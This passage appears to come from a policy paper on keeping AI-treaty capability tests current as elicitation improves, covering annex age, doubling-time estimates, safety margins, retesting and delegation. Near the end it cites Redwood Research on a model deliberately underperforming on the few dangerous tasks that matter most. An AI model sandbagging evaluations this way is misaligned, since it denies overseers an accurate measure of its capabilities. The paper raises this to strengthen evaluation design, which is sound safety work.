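When latency is longer than a year, governments making yearly revisions have to draft each version before the previous one takes effect. A short latency doesn't help if $C$ has no end. The table omits ratification because each party joins at its own time, and it omits the IAEA's reporting lists because nobody has ever used the simplified procedure for amending them.

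An objection also keeps the previous version in force longer. If an uncontested annex under the CWC's rules were followed by one that an objection delayed by eight months, the older version would be 38 months old on its last day instead of 30.

Compared with yearly revisions, a four-year cycle adds 18 months to an annex's mean age and 36 months to its age on the last day, whatever the latency. The SOLAS annex reaches six and a half years even though its row assumes that experts time their proposal to catch the next common date. Even under the anti-doping procedure, an annex on a four-year cycle would have a mean age of 33 months, about the same as under the Novichok procedure with yearly revisions. Drafters who win a short objection period and then accept a four-year cycle would lose most of the time they had saved.

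### From age to error

If better elicitation adds $g$ points a year to the score of a fixed model, an annex of age $A$ years understates that score by

$$E(A) = \min(E_0 + gA,\ 100 - S),$$

where $S$ is the official score out of 100 and $E_0$ is the shortfall that existed when the experts finished collecting evidence. $E_0$ can be large. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differed by 37 points on the same day, and a faster treaty would not have helped with that.

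The second term limits the error because test scores cannot exceed 100. The hypothetical Model A scored 38, so its score can be too low by at most 62 points. Once the error reaches 62 points, better elicitation no longer increases it, although the model may become more dangerous on harder tasks.

Some evaluators report a time horizon instead of a score. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Horizons have grown exponentially, so the natural measure of error is a factor:

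$$2^{A/D},$$

where $D$ is the doubling time. Take an age of 600 days, the latency of the Novichok listing with no drafting time added. If the horizon doubles every 122 days, or four months, the factor is $2^{600/122}$, or about 30. If it doubles every 207 days, a little under seven months, the factor is about 7.5. A model that the annex rated at one hour could then manage tasks of 30 hours in the first case and 7.5 hours in the second.

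These factors apply only if elicitation improves as fast as the whole trend, which it almost certainly does not.

### Measured doubling times

METR's 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the 50% horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have accelerated in 2024. Later estimates vary a good deal:

| Estimate | Date | Tasks and period | Doubling time | Factor after 600 days |
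|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | November 2025 | Hacking | 8 months | 5.5 |
| METR | January 2026 | Software, since 2019 | 196 days | 8 |
| METR | January 2026 | Software, since 2023 | 131 days | 24 |
| METR | January 2026 | Software, since 2024 | 89 days | 110 |
| AISI | February 2026 | Hacking, since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 18 |
| AISI, from METR's data | May 2026 | Software, since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 26 |
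| METR, as reported in the press | November 2026 | Software | 3.6 months | 44 |

The January figures come from METR (2026), which had added longer tasks to its test suite and moved to new evaluation software. Including Claude Mythos Preview lowers AISI's estimate from METR's data to four months. That model and GPT-5.5 also did much better than AISI's own trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether a faster trend had begun.

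The last row is second-hand. METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The 3.6-month figure comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which takes it from the news site The Information.

Because $D$ is in the exponent, a modest disagreement about its value produces a large disagreement about the error. METR's three figures for $D$ from January give factors from 8 to 110 for the same 600 days.

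The choice of tasks also affects the result. When METR changed its task suite, the estimated time horizon of GPT-5 rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, mostly because of the new tasks and chance. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

Long tasks are the weakest part of the data. METR's January suite has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, but only 5 of them had been timed with people, and METR estimated the times for the rest. By May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. AISI's suite has the same problem, with no task longer than 12 hours.

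The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, which equals almost five months of progress at a four-month doubling time. A treaty limit of, say, eight hours would therefore be hard to apply even on the day it was agreed.

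Benchmarks may also exaggerate what models can do in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares horizons projected from benchmark results with company data on real research tasks. After adjusting OpenAI's figures for unclear or unsolvable assignments, he estimates that its agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes. The benchmark projection was 33 times longer. He also finds that the horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly than projected between June and October 2026. A treaty test would probably consist of tidy, automatically scored tasks, so the benchmark trend is still the right one for estimating the error in the test's results, but it is a poor guide to how much extra danger that error represents.

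### Why the trend is an upper bound

Write $H(m, e)$ for the horizon of model $m$ under elicitation $e$. When the experts finish collecting evidence, the best model is $m_0$ and the annex prescribes the best elicitation of the day, $e_0$. When the annex has reached age $A$, the best model is $m_1$ and the best elicitation is $e_1$. The growth over that time splits into two parts:

$$2^{A/D} = \frac{H(m_1, e_1)}{H(m_0, e_0)} = \frac{H(m_1, e_0)}{H(m_0, e_0)} \times \frac{H(m_1, e_1)}{H(m_1, e_0)}.$$

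The first fraction on the right is the improvement from the old model to the new one under the old elicitation. An outdated annex still measures this improvement. The second fraction is the error. If the new model does at least as well as the old one under the old annex, the first fraction is at least 1, so the error is at most $2^{A/D}$.

METR's trend includes both parts because METR updates its elicitation for each model. It tries the model on a small set of development tasks, picks a scaffold such as ReAct, Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, and fixes obvious faults before running the main test. According to Starace, METR's researchers spent two to three engineer-weeks on scaffolds for two models and less on the others, and they regard their published horizons as reasonable lower bounds.

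AISI does nearly the opposite. Because it keeps its simple scaffold and token cap fixed, its trend mostly reflects the first fraction. The models behind its 4.7-month estimate pre-date Mythos Preview, as do those behind the 4.2 months it calculated from METR's data, and both series start in late 2024. If the two kinds of task were equally hard to improve on, the difference in growth would be a rough measure of what better elicitation adds:

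$$\frac{1}{4.2} - \frac{1}{4.7} \approx 0.025 \text{ doublings a month}.$$

Over 600 days this comes to half a doubling, or an error factor of about 1.4, compared with 26 for the full trend.

That estimate is fragile. Depending on which model is left out, AISI's doubling time ranges from 4.1 to 5.0 months, which is enough to eliminate the difference or raise the factor to about 1.7. Hacking and general software work are also different skills. And because AISI caps tokens, this comparison may greatly understate the effect of larger budgets. Still, a trend measured with nearly fixed elicitation has been almost as steep as one measured with updated elicitation, which would be surprising if elicitation were responsible for most of the growth.

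METR's 2025 paper has a similar implication, because it attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability, better recovery from mistakes, and stronger reasoning and tool use. But scaffolds can help with all of these, so this evidence is only suggestive.

### Three rates of improvement

A procedure is fast enough if the error stays small until the annex's last day. Model A scored 38 under a limit of 50, so an error of 12 points or more would be enough to clear it wrongly. That gives a simple condition, with the starting shortfall $E_0$ set to zero:

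$$T + L + C < \frac{12}{g}.$$

For time horizons, the equivalent is an error of less than a factor of two, so the annex must always be younger than one doubling time.

| Case | Rate | Greatest age allowed | Fast enough with 6 months' drafting and yearly revisions | Fast enough with 3 months' drafting and two revisions a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converged scaffolds | 2 points a year | 72 months | All except SOLAS on its four-year cycle | All |
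| Moderate gain | 10 points a year | 14 months | None | Anti-doping list, and the 1961 drug convention if the notice goes out promptly |
| Full trend | Doubling every 4 months | 4 months | None | None |

Some scaffolds have converged in performance. Liu and Han's comparison of Claude Code releases a year apart found no clear gain, and the comparison of successive Qwen Code releases found none either. METR's tests in 2025 and 2026 support the same conclusion. It ran several models in both Vivaria, the evaluation software it built in 2023, and the newer Inspect. On the new tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon was 56 minutes in one and 57 in the other, and o3's was 116 and 119. On the older tasks, the largest difference was for GPT-4o, at 9.2 minutes in Vivaria and 6.0 in Inspect.

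In that last case the older system did better, so changing the scaffold does not always help. The difference is a factor of 1.5, or two to three months of progress at recent rates. The treaty procedure hardly matters here. An annex under the CWC's rules would be off by 5 points on its last day if nobody objected, and by about 6 if an objection delayed it as long as the Novichok listing.

The few dated comparisons of fixed models each span very roughly a year. They show no clear gain for Claude Opus 5, and gains of 8 points for GPT-4, 2 and 22 for Gemma-3-4B, and 7 for SmolLM3-3B. The median is 7 points. Rounding it up to 10 for a moderate gain is sensible because the error always favours the model, but the choice of 10 is a judgement.

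Six months of drafting and a year between revisions add up to 18 months. If elicitation improves by 10 points a year, that is more than the condition allows, even if the treaty procedure takes no time. With three months of drafting and two revisions a year, the anti-doping procedure would keep the error to 10 points. Under the CWC procedure, the error would reach 17.5 points without an objection and about 24 with one like Russia's.

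Under the full trend, no procedure in the treaty record is close to fast enough. An annex adopted under the anti-doping rules would already be nine months old when it took effect, and the error could by then be almost fivefold. A technical body that drafted for one month, put its changes into effect immediately and revised the test every quarter would just meet the four-month condition. The technical body in Scher and colleagues' draft could work this way.

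OpenAI's internal figures give a similar limit for scores. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026. At that rate, about 39 points a year, the error would reach 12 points in less than four months, and Model A's error would reach its maximum of 62 points after about 19 months. This is also a limit rather than an estimate, because new models were behind much of the rise and staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents.

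Protocols can't age at the full trend rate for long, because elicitation alone would have to take a model from one-hour tasks to 64-hour tasks within two years, and no experiment on a fixed model has come close to that. For short hacking exercises and coding tasks, the first two cases are the realistic range. Tests of long attacks on unfamiliar networks are harder to place. If their error grew by 15 to 35 points in the first year, as the ARC-AGI-3 results suggest it might, the maximum allowable age would be between four and ten months. Only a technical body, or an anti-doping procedure with very little drafting and frequent revisions, could update a protocol that quickly.

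### Lag without a treaty

Academic researchers can update their tests without any government's consent, but they also fall behind. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined published evaluations of language models in medicine, law, coding, education and other fields. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to compare the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of the test. The research group Epoch AI builds this index from many benchmarks and sets GPT-5's score at 150.

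An earlier version, as Starace cites it, covered 4,766 papers and found a median gap of 10.85 points. The September 2026 version covers 18,574 papers and found a median gap of 10.45 points among the 12,668 with usable data. The gap has been widening by about 4 points a year. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, was still the most common main model in papers published in early 2026.

Epoch puts progress since late 2024 at 14 points a year, and OpenAI's version of the index gives 16.4 since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). A gap of 10.45 points is therefore worth

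$$\frac{10.45}{14} \times 12 \approx 9 \text{ months},$$

or between seven and eight months at the faster rate. Naam's rule of thumb, that five ECI points go with one doubling of the 80% horizon, would make it a fourfold difference in task length.

The nine-month estimate relies on Gringras and Salahshoor's assumption that tests took place 180 days before publication, since most papers do not state when they were done. Counting from the publication date instead, they found a median gap of 14.84 points, or about 13 months. In the 746 usable papers that did state a test date, the median gap was 3.52 points, or three months. Those papers may come from more careful researchers, but the result makes "three to nine months" a safer description than "nine months".

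This lag also differs from the one in an annex, because the researchers tested old or cheap models, whereas treaty evaluators would test whatever model a company submitted. The researchers' testing methods are a closer parallel. Of the papers with full text available that covered models able to reason at length before answering, 21% stated whether this reasoning was turned on. Only 36 of 3,052 papers, about 1%, reported every setting that applied to their model, such as prompts, tools and scaffolding.

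Several slightly outdated settings can together do more harm than any one of them. If an annex fixed nine settings and each preserved 95% of a model's performance, the model would keep only $0.95^9$, or 63%, of it. At 90% each, it would keep 39%. Gringras and Salahshoor use these figures as an illustration and note that real settings interact, so a generous budget may make up for a weak scaffold.

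A panel that drafted an annex from the published literature would start with months-old evidence, usually without details of how the models were tested. It would do better to run its own tests. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, including choosing a scaffold, so a panel could test several leading models and still finish a draft within three months if governments did not have to negotiate each setting.

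## Margins, retest intervals and wording that allow for later gains

Drafters who cannot speed up a treaty procedure can write the testing annex so that later gains in elicitation do less harm. They can set the test threshold below the real limit, require evaluators to retest models after release, or require the best available elicitation instead of naming a scaffold. If elicitation adds 10 points a year, repeated tests with current methods would cut the margin needed in the hypothetical hacking test from 16 points to 5. These remedies work poorly for a model whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can withdraw it after a bad result.

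### A margin below the limit

A safety margin is the distance between the test threshold and the real limit. METR (2024) included one in an example protocol for testing whether a model could do serious harm without human help. An evaluator runs the model on a set of tasks and calculates a score. The evaluator then raises the score to allow for what the model might do after more training or some number of months of elicitation work, and compares the result with the threshold. The adjustment depends on the developer's plans. A developer that wants to publish the weights, for example, has to allow for fine-tuning by outsiders.

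A treaty can get the same effect by lowering the threshold. With a yearly gain of $g$ points and an annex that is $A$ years old, the threshold is the limit minus $gA$. For a limit of 50, a gain of 10 points a year and an age of 600 days, as long as the Novichok procedure took,

$$50 - 10 \times \frac{600}{365} \approx 33.6.$$

A model that solves 34 tasks or more would therefore fail. Model A, which solves 38 under the annex and 57 with better elicitation, would no longer pass. But the 600 days don't include drafting or the time an annex spends in force. An annex under that procedure could be 38 months old by its last day in force, which would require a margin of 32 points and a threshold of 19.

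With a margin, some harmless models fail too. Suppose companies submit 100 models, one at each official score from 0 to 99, when the annex is 600 days old. The table compares thresholds of 34 and 50.

| True gain per year | Dangerous models cleared at 50 | Dangerous models cleared at 34 | Harmless models restricted at 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| 2 points | 3 | 0 | 13 |
| 10 points | 16 | 0 | 0 |
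| 20 points | 32 | 16 | 0 |

If elicitation adds only 2 points a year, which is closer to the evidence for familiar tasks, 13 of the 16 models that the margin stops are harmless. The makers of those 13 could fairly complain, and their governments would have a reason to oppose any margin.

For time horizons, the margin is a factor by which the limit is divided. If better elicitation lengthens time horizons by a factor of 1.4 over 600 days, the rough estimate from comparing AISI's trend with METR's, a limit of eight hours becomes a threshold of 5.7 hours. If elicitation accounted for the whole trend, with time horizons doubling every four months, the threshold would be 16 minutes, which no government with a large AI industry would accept.

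A treaty threshold set with a wide margin can quickly become very restrictive. In 2024, METR cautiously judged that a model with a time horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even after a fourfold scale-up. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came within a few minutes of one hour on METR's later measure, which is calculated differently, and the leading models of 2026 far exceed one hour. A treaty that had adopted that threshold would now restrict all of those leading models.

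The margin also needs to be slightly larger to allow for chance. METR wants evaluators to be 95% confident that a model is below the threshold, and otherwise to repeat the tests or treat the model as above it. If each task counts as an independent trial, a model that solves 30 of 100 tasks has a 95% range of about 21 to 39. That range includes 34, so the model would need more runs before release.

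A margin could also grow as the annex ages. The threshold might start at 50 on the day the experts finish collecting evidence and fall by 10 points a year until a new version takes effect. Models tested early would then not face a stricter threshold because of gains that had yet to happen. A falling threshold would also give a company with a doubtful model a reason to want fresh evidence, whereas under an ordinary annex that company gains when governments fail to agree on an update. The parties would have to agree on the rate in advance, though, and there is little evidence for any particular rate.

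Scher and colleagues build a margin into their limit on training. They set the cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP slightly below the level of the leading models of August 2025, partly as a buffer against better algorithms. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, the cap would have to fall by a factor of

$$3^{600/365} \approx 6$$

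over 600 days to keep the same models out of reach. Their draft tries to avoid this by banning much of the research that produces better algorithms, which is a far heavier burden than a margin.

### Testing again after release

The most developed rules on repeated testing are in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Commission released the code on 10 July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Developers that sign its safety chapter write a framework describing how they assess and limit serious risks. According to the law firm Kennedys, they must then run lighter-touch evaluations at set trigger points throughout a model's life. They must also reassess the framework whenever they have reason to think it has become inadequate, and at least every 12 months after the model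 goes on the market.

The yearly duty applies to the company's framework, so it does not guarantee a full retest of every model. The points that trigger evaluations matter more. In METR's (2025) sample framework for the code, developers define when they will run light and full evaluations, both during development and after release. A well-chosen trigger, such as the publication of a scaffold that greatly improves an older model, could lead to a retest within weeks.

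An uncontested change under the CWC takes about twelve months. A company following the code would have reviewed its framework at least once during the 600 days of the Novichok procedure. However, the EU gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A similar grace period in an AI agreement would leave existing models outside the test for 730 days, longer than it took to list the Novichok agents.

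Retesting has no value if the annex names a fixed scaffold and budget, because the same model will get the same score, apart from chance. Evaluators have to use current methods each time, and the margin then only needs to cover gains before the next test. The table applies this to a limit of 50, with a margin that assumes gains of 10 points a year. The last column shows how many harmless models, out of the same 100, would be restricted if the true gain were only 2 points a year.

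| Testing rule | Margin | Threshold | Harmless models restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed annex, 600 days old | 16.4 points | 34 | 13 |
| Current methods, retest every 12 months | 10 points | 40 | 8 |
| Current methods, retest every 6 months | 5 points | 45 | 4 |
| Current methods, retest every 3 months | 2.5 points | 48 | 2 |

Shortening the retest interval to six months gives most of the benefit. METR designed its 2024 protocol so that a small team could complete it in around a month with a few million dollars. At $3 million a test, checking a dozen models twice a year would cost $72 million a year. The actual cost would probably be lower, since evaluators could reuse tasks and software, and even $72 million is small compared with what leading companies spend on AI.

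Companies would also face uncertainty, because a model could be lawful in January and unlawful in July without any change to the model or the treaty. Customers who had built products on the model would need time to switch, so an agreement might let the company keep selling it for a short period with extra safeguards.

### Models that cannot be recalled

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out the condition that periodic testing depends on. If evaluators have more skill and time than the people who might misuse a model, the most dangerous result they get from it is a reasonable upper bound on what those people could do. A team of 100 full-time contractors, for example, probably has more people and more skill than all the lone terrorists likely to try.

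That bound holds only for the conditions of the test. Scaffolds and post-training improve, so evaluators have to repeat the test. They can read the same new research as the terrorists, which keeps them ahead of the terrorists. As long as the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can notice a dangerous gain and limit access.

Once a model's weights have been published or stolen, a bad test result comes too late to recall them. Evaluators would have to predict every later improvement by anyone, and Redwood Research doubts that a developer could substitute for the entire machine-learning research community. The margin also keeps growing, because no later test can end the period it has to cover. If elicitation adds 10 points a year, a limit of 50 points would require a threshold of zero to cover five years of gains. At 2 points a year, a threshold of 30 would cover ten years.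 How strict a rule on open-weight models must be therefore depends on whether elicitation gains level off, and the evidence so far is inconclusive for long and unfamiliar tasks.

Scher and colleagues face this problem with models that already exist. They estimate that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP by mid-2025, and the weights of many were public. They think it is infeasible to stop people from using those models, so their draft instead caps further training of them at $10^{23}$ FLOP.

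This would prevent major rebuilding but not elicitation that needs little compute. Better scaffolds, for example, need no training. The agents in PostTrainBench had ten hours on one high-end processor to improve a small model. By the figure in the draft's definitions, an Nvidia H100 can perform at most about $4 \times 10^{19}$ operations in that time. That is less than a two-thousandth of the cap and far below the $10^{22}$ FLOP at which monitoring begins.

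Deliberate underperformance by a model is harder to allow for than gradual progress. Redwood Research notes that a model might underperform only on the few tasks that matter most. If evaluators have ten dangerous tasks and train the model on five to bring out its full ability, it could still underperform on one of the others. A safety margin can cover a small shortfall, but no yearly rate predicts its size.

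### Wording that stays current

An annex that requires "the strongest elicitation available" does not need an amendment whenever someone publishes a better scaffold. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), part of the EU code, takes this approach. It often requires "at least the state of the art", but allows a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out serious risk. Evaluators can thus clear a weak model with less work and save the full effort for stronger ones.

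Proving that a company met the standard is difficult. Nobody can show that no better method exists, and "available" could mean available to the public, to the company or to an intelligence service. Under the code, as summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), elicitation must match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model, as well as its expected use. That narrows the question, but governments must still agree on who those people are. A test based on a lone criminal's abilities will be much weaker than one based on a state's.

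METR offers a more practical standard in its elicitation guidelines. Evaluators should use the "best available scaffolding + tooling", with a minimum of step-by-step reasoning, a command line and some way to handle tasks longer than the context window. The guidelines, METR (2024), then sort the remaining failures by how easily someone could fix them:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that works on almost any task, such as a refusal to help or a misformatted answer. Evaluators fix them or count the attempt as a success.
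- Real failures have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea. Evaluators try to reduce them on practice tasks, but they leave any that occur in the final test.
- Trade-offs have a fix that helps on some tasks and may hurt on others. Evaluators may correct them in the final test or work on the most important ones beforehand.

An outside reviewer can read the records and check whether the evaluators treated each failure correctly. Saving the legal documents in the wrong folder, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro did, would probably count as a spurious failure, so a test run this way would not have marked the documents wrong. METR published the guidelines before it had carried out a full evaluation with this method, and described them as reasoned guesses.

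At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically and that their safety margin is large enough. METR suggests checking this later by having another team try to do better. A treaty could make this a formal challenge. For example, if Model A's maker reported a score of 46, an official team would have 30 days to beat it. If the team reached 57, the first result would not count. The team should use only methods public on the date of the original test. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether the maker had made too little effort or the field had moved on.

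An annex can combine a fixed minimum with the open standard. It would name a scaffold and a budget that every company must use, and also require tests with any stronger methods that meet the standard. The highest score would be the official one. If the parties could not agree on what counted as stronger, they would still have the minimum test, so they would be no worse off than with a closed list.

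A deal can also set the test budget in money, so that it buys more tokens as prices fall. METR's protocol allows at least twice the cost of paying a person to do the task. For an eight-hour task at a hypothetical wage of $100 an hour, that is $1,600, which buys 320 million tokens at $5 per million. If the token price halves, the same money buys 640 million tokens, and governments don't have to decide anything. Even 320 million is more than three times the 100 million tokens that AISI allows in its cyber ranges.

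The same protocol has a scoring rule that lets experts add or replace tasks without moving the threshold. It groups tasks into levels by how long they take a person. Level 0 tasks take 1 to 4 minutes, and each further level takes four times as long. The model's average success rates at all levels add up to a number $L$, which gives a horizon in hours of

$$H = \frac{4^L}{60}.$$

A model with success rates of 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% at the first five levels, and 0% at all higher levels, has $L = 3.34$ and a horizon of 1.7 hours. Each level keeps the same weight however many tasks it contains, so new tasks should not change the expected score, though METR had not checked this experimentally. If it holds, a technical body could replace leaked tasks without reopening the argument about the limit.

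### Delegation, early application and an urgent track

Drafters can also shorten the procedure. If they delegate the test method to a technical body, a new version can apply on the day the body approves it. Under provisional application, states follow a text after adopting it but before it formally binds them. IMO came close to this when it invited governments to apply its dangerous goods update voluntarily a year early. An urgent track keeps the normal steps but shortens some, for example by requiring a special session soon after an objection.

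The Novichok timetable shows how much time each would save. The special session in the table meets within 30 days of the end of the objection period.

| Change to the procedure | Days saved | Days left from proposal to effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 600 |
| Provisional application from adoption | 193 | 407 |
| Special session | 197 | 403 |
| Special session and provisional application | 390 | 210 |
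| Delegated decision with immediate effect | 600 | 0 |

Combining a special session with provisional application makes a contested change almost as fast as a narcotics listing, and the states still vote on it. But as in the Novichok case, an earlier session would leave less time to agree on a common text.

The main objection to all these shortcuts is that states have not consented to the result. A government may have to change its law before it can apply a new rule, and provisional application gives it no time for that. If it can refuse the rule, companies may again choose the country with the easier test. With delegation, the parties consent in advance to whatever the body decides, and a legislature may regard that as giving the body unlimited authority.

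This objection is stronger when the technical body changes the limit than when it changes the test method. A government that ratified a limit on dangerous hacking ability has already accepted that models above it are unlawful, so the body is only applying that rule if a better scaffold shows that Model A is above the limit. Lowering the limit from 50 to 40 would create a new rule. Drafters could therefore let the body update the method but require a vote to change the limit. Governments would still dispute this distinction when a new method led to a company's product being banned, as with Model A.

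### Update clauses in draft agreements

The draft agreement that MIRI published in November 2025 relies heavily on delegation. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents it as an example, and Scher and colleagues describe many of its numbers as best guesses that need more study. The numbers would therefore have to change, and the draft provides several ways to change them.

The Coalition Technical Body tests models trained within the permitted limits, using methods it chooses, to find out whether the limits need revision. A high score gives the body evidence for lowering the computing threshold, though it does not by itself make the model unlawful. Under this design, an outdated test would leave the threshold too high. The body can also order a pause in a training run, without changing any threshold, if monitoring reveals worrying abilities.

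The thirty-day emergency power covers the computing thresholds, the size of chip cluster that requires monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research. The draft has no rule on whether the body's head could impose a vetoed change again the next day. A veto-holder whose company was about to lose a product would have a strong reason to use the veto, so the fast route is secure only for changes that both governments will accept.

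The draft handles training methods differently, limiting any training run above $10^{22}$ FLOP to techniques on a list that the technical body maintains. Delay in updating this list makes the rules stricter, because a new method stays forbidden until the body adds it, whereas an outdated testing annex makes the rules looser. The list does not cover scaffolds and prompts.

Changes to the main text need only the agreement of the Executive Council and take effect immediately. Other parties may recommend amendments but have no vote. A party that disagrees can withdraw, but it must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. Because these terms make leaving so difficult, continued membership is weak evidence of consent. All parties can attend a review conference every three years, an interval that Scher and colleagues think may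 be too long.

Other proposals with draft treaty text show a similar tension between firmness and flexibility. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) draws on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the CWC. Scher and colleagues note that the Non-Proliferation Treaty has never been amended and has adapted through conferences every five years. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a joint project to build highly capable AI, modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat, and aims to avoid locking in major decisions where possible.

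### Reasons to change slowly

Slow amendment procedures can protect an agreement from both hasty loosening and needless tightening. Scher and colleagues defend their consensus rule for amendments because it makes the agreement resilient to short-term pressure to relax the thresholds. They also worry that overzealous officials could impose misguided restrictions that bring the public little benefit. A stable test also lets companies plan for it and researchers compare results from different years. When the test changes, evaluators could preserve some of these benefits by running the old and new versions side by side for a few months.

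The timing of a revision can be political. A government might ask for a harder test just before a rival country's company launches a product, or an easier one just before a launch by one of its own companies. METR raised a similar concern in 2024, warning that if evaluators revise a test because a model has crossed the threshold, the developer may face intense pressure to shape the new test so that the model passes, and the original commitment then loses its force.

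Requiring consensus guards against this, but it blocks improvements as easily as favours. An agreement could instead let the technical body strengthen the prescribed elicitation at any time, but require a vote and a long waiting period to weaken it. Stronger elicitation can only reveal more of what a model can do, so a mistaken increase is easier to correct than a mistaken reduction. The exception is a method that teaches the model a new skill, so the technical body could not be allowed to change limits on fine-tuning data through the fast route.

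Sometimes a model fails because the test is flawed. METR thought that crossing an early threshold should often lead to a pause and a better evaluation, rather than straight to expensive precautions. A treaty should put the pause first. If Model A scores 57 and its maker blames faulty tasks, the model should stay off the market while independent experts examine the complaint. The company then has an interest in a quick and convincing review.
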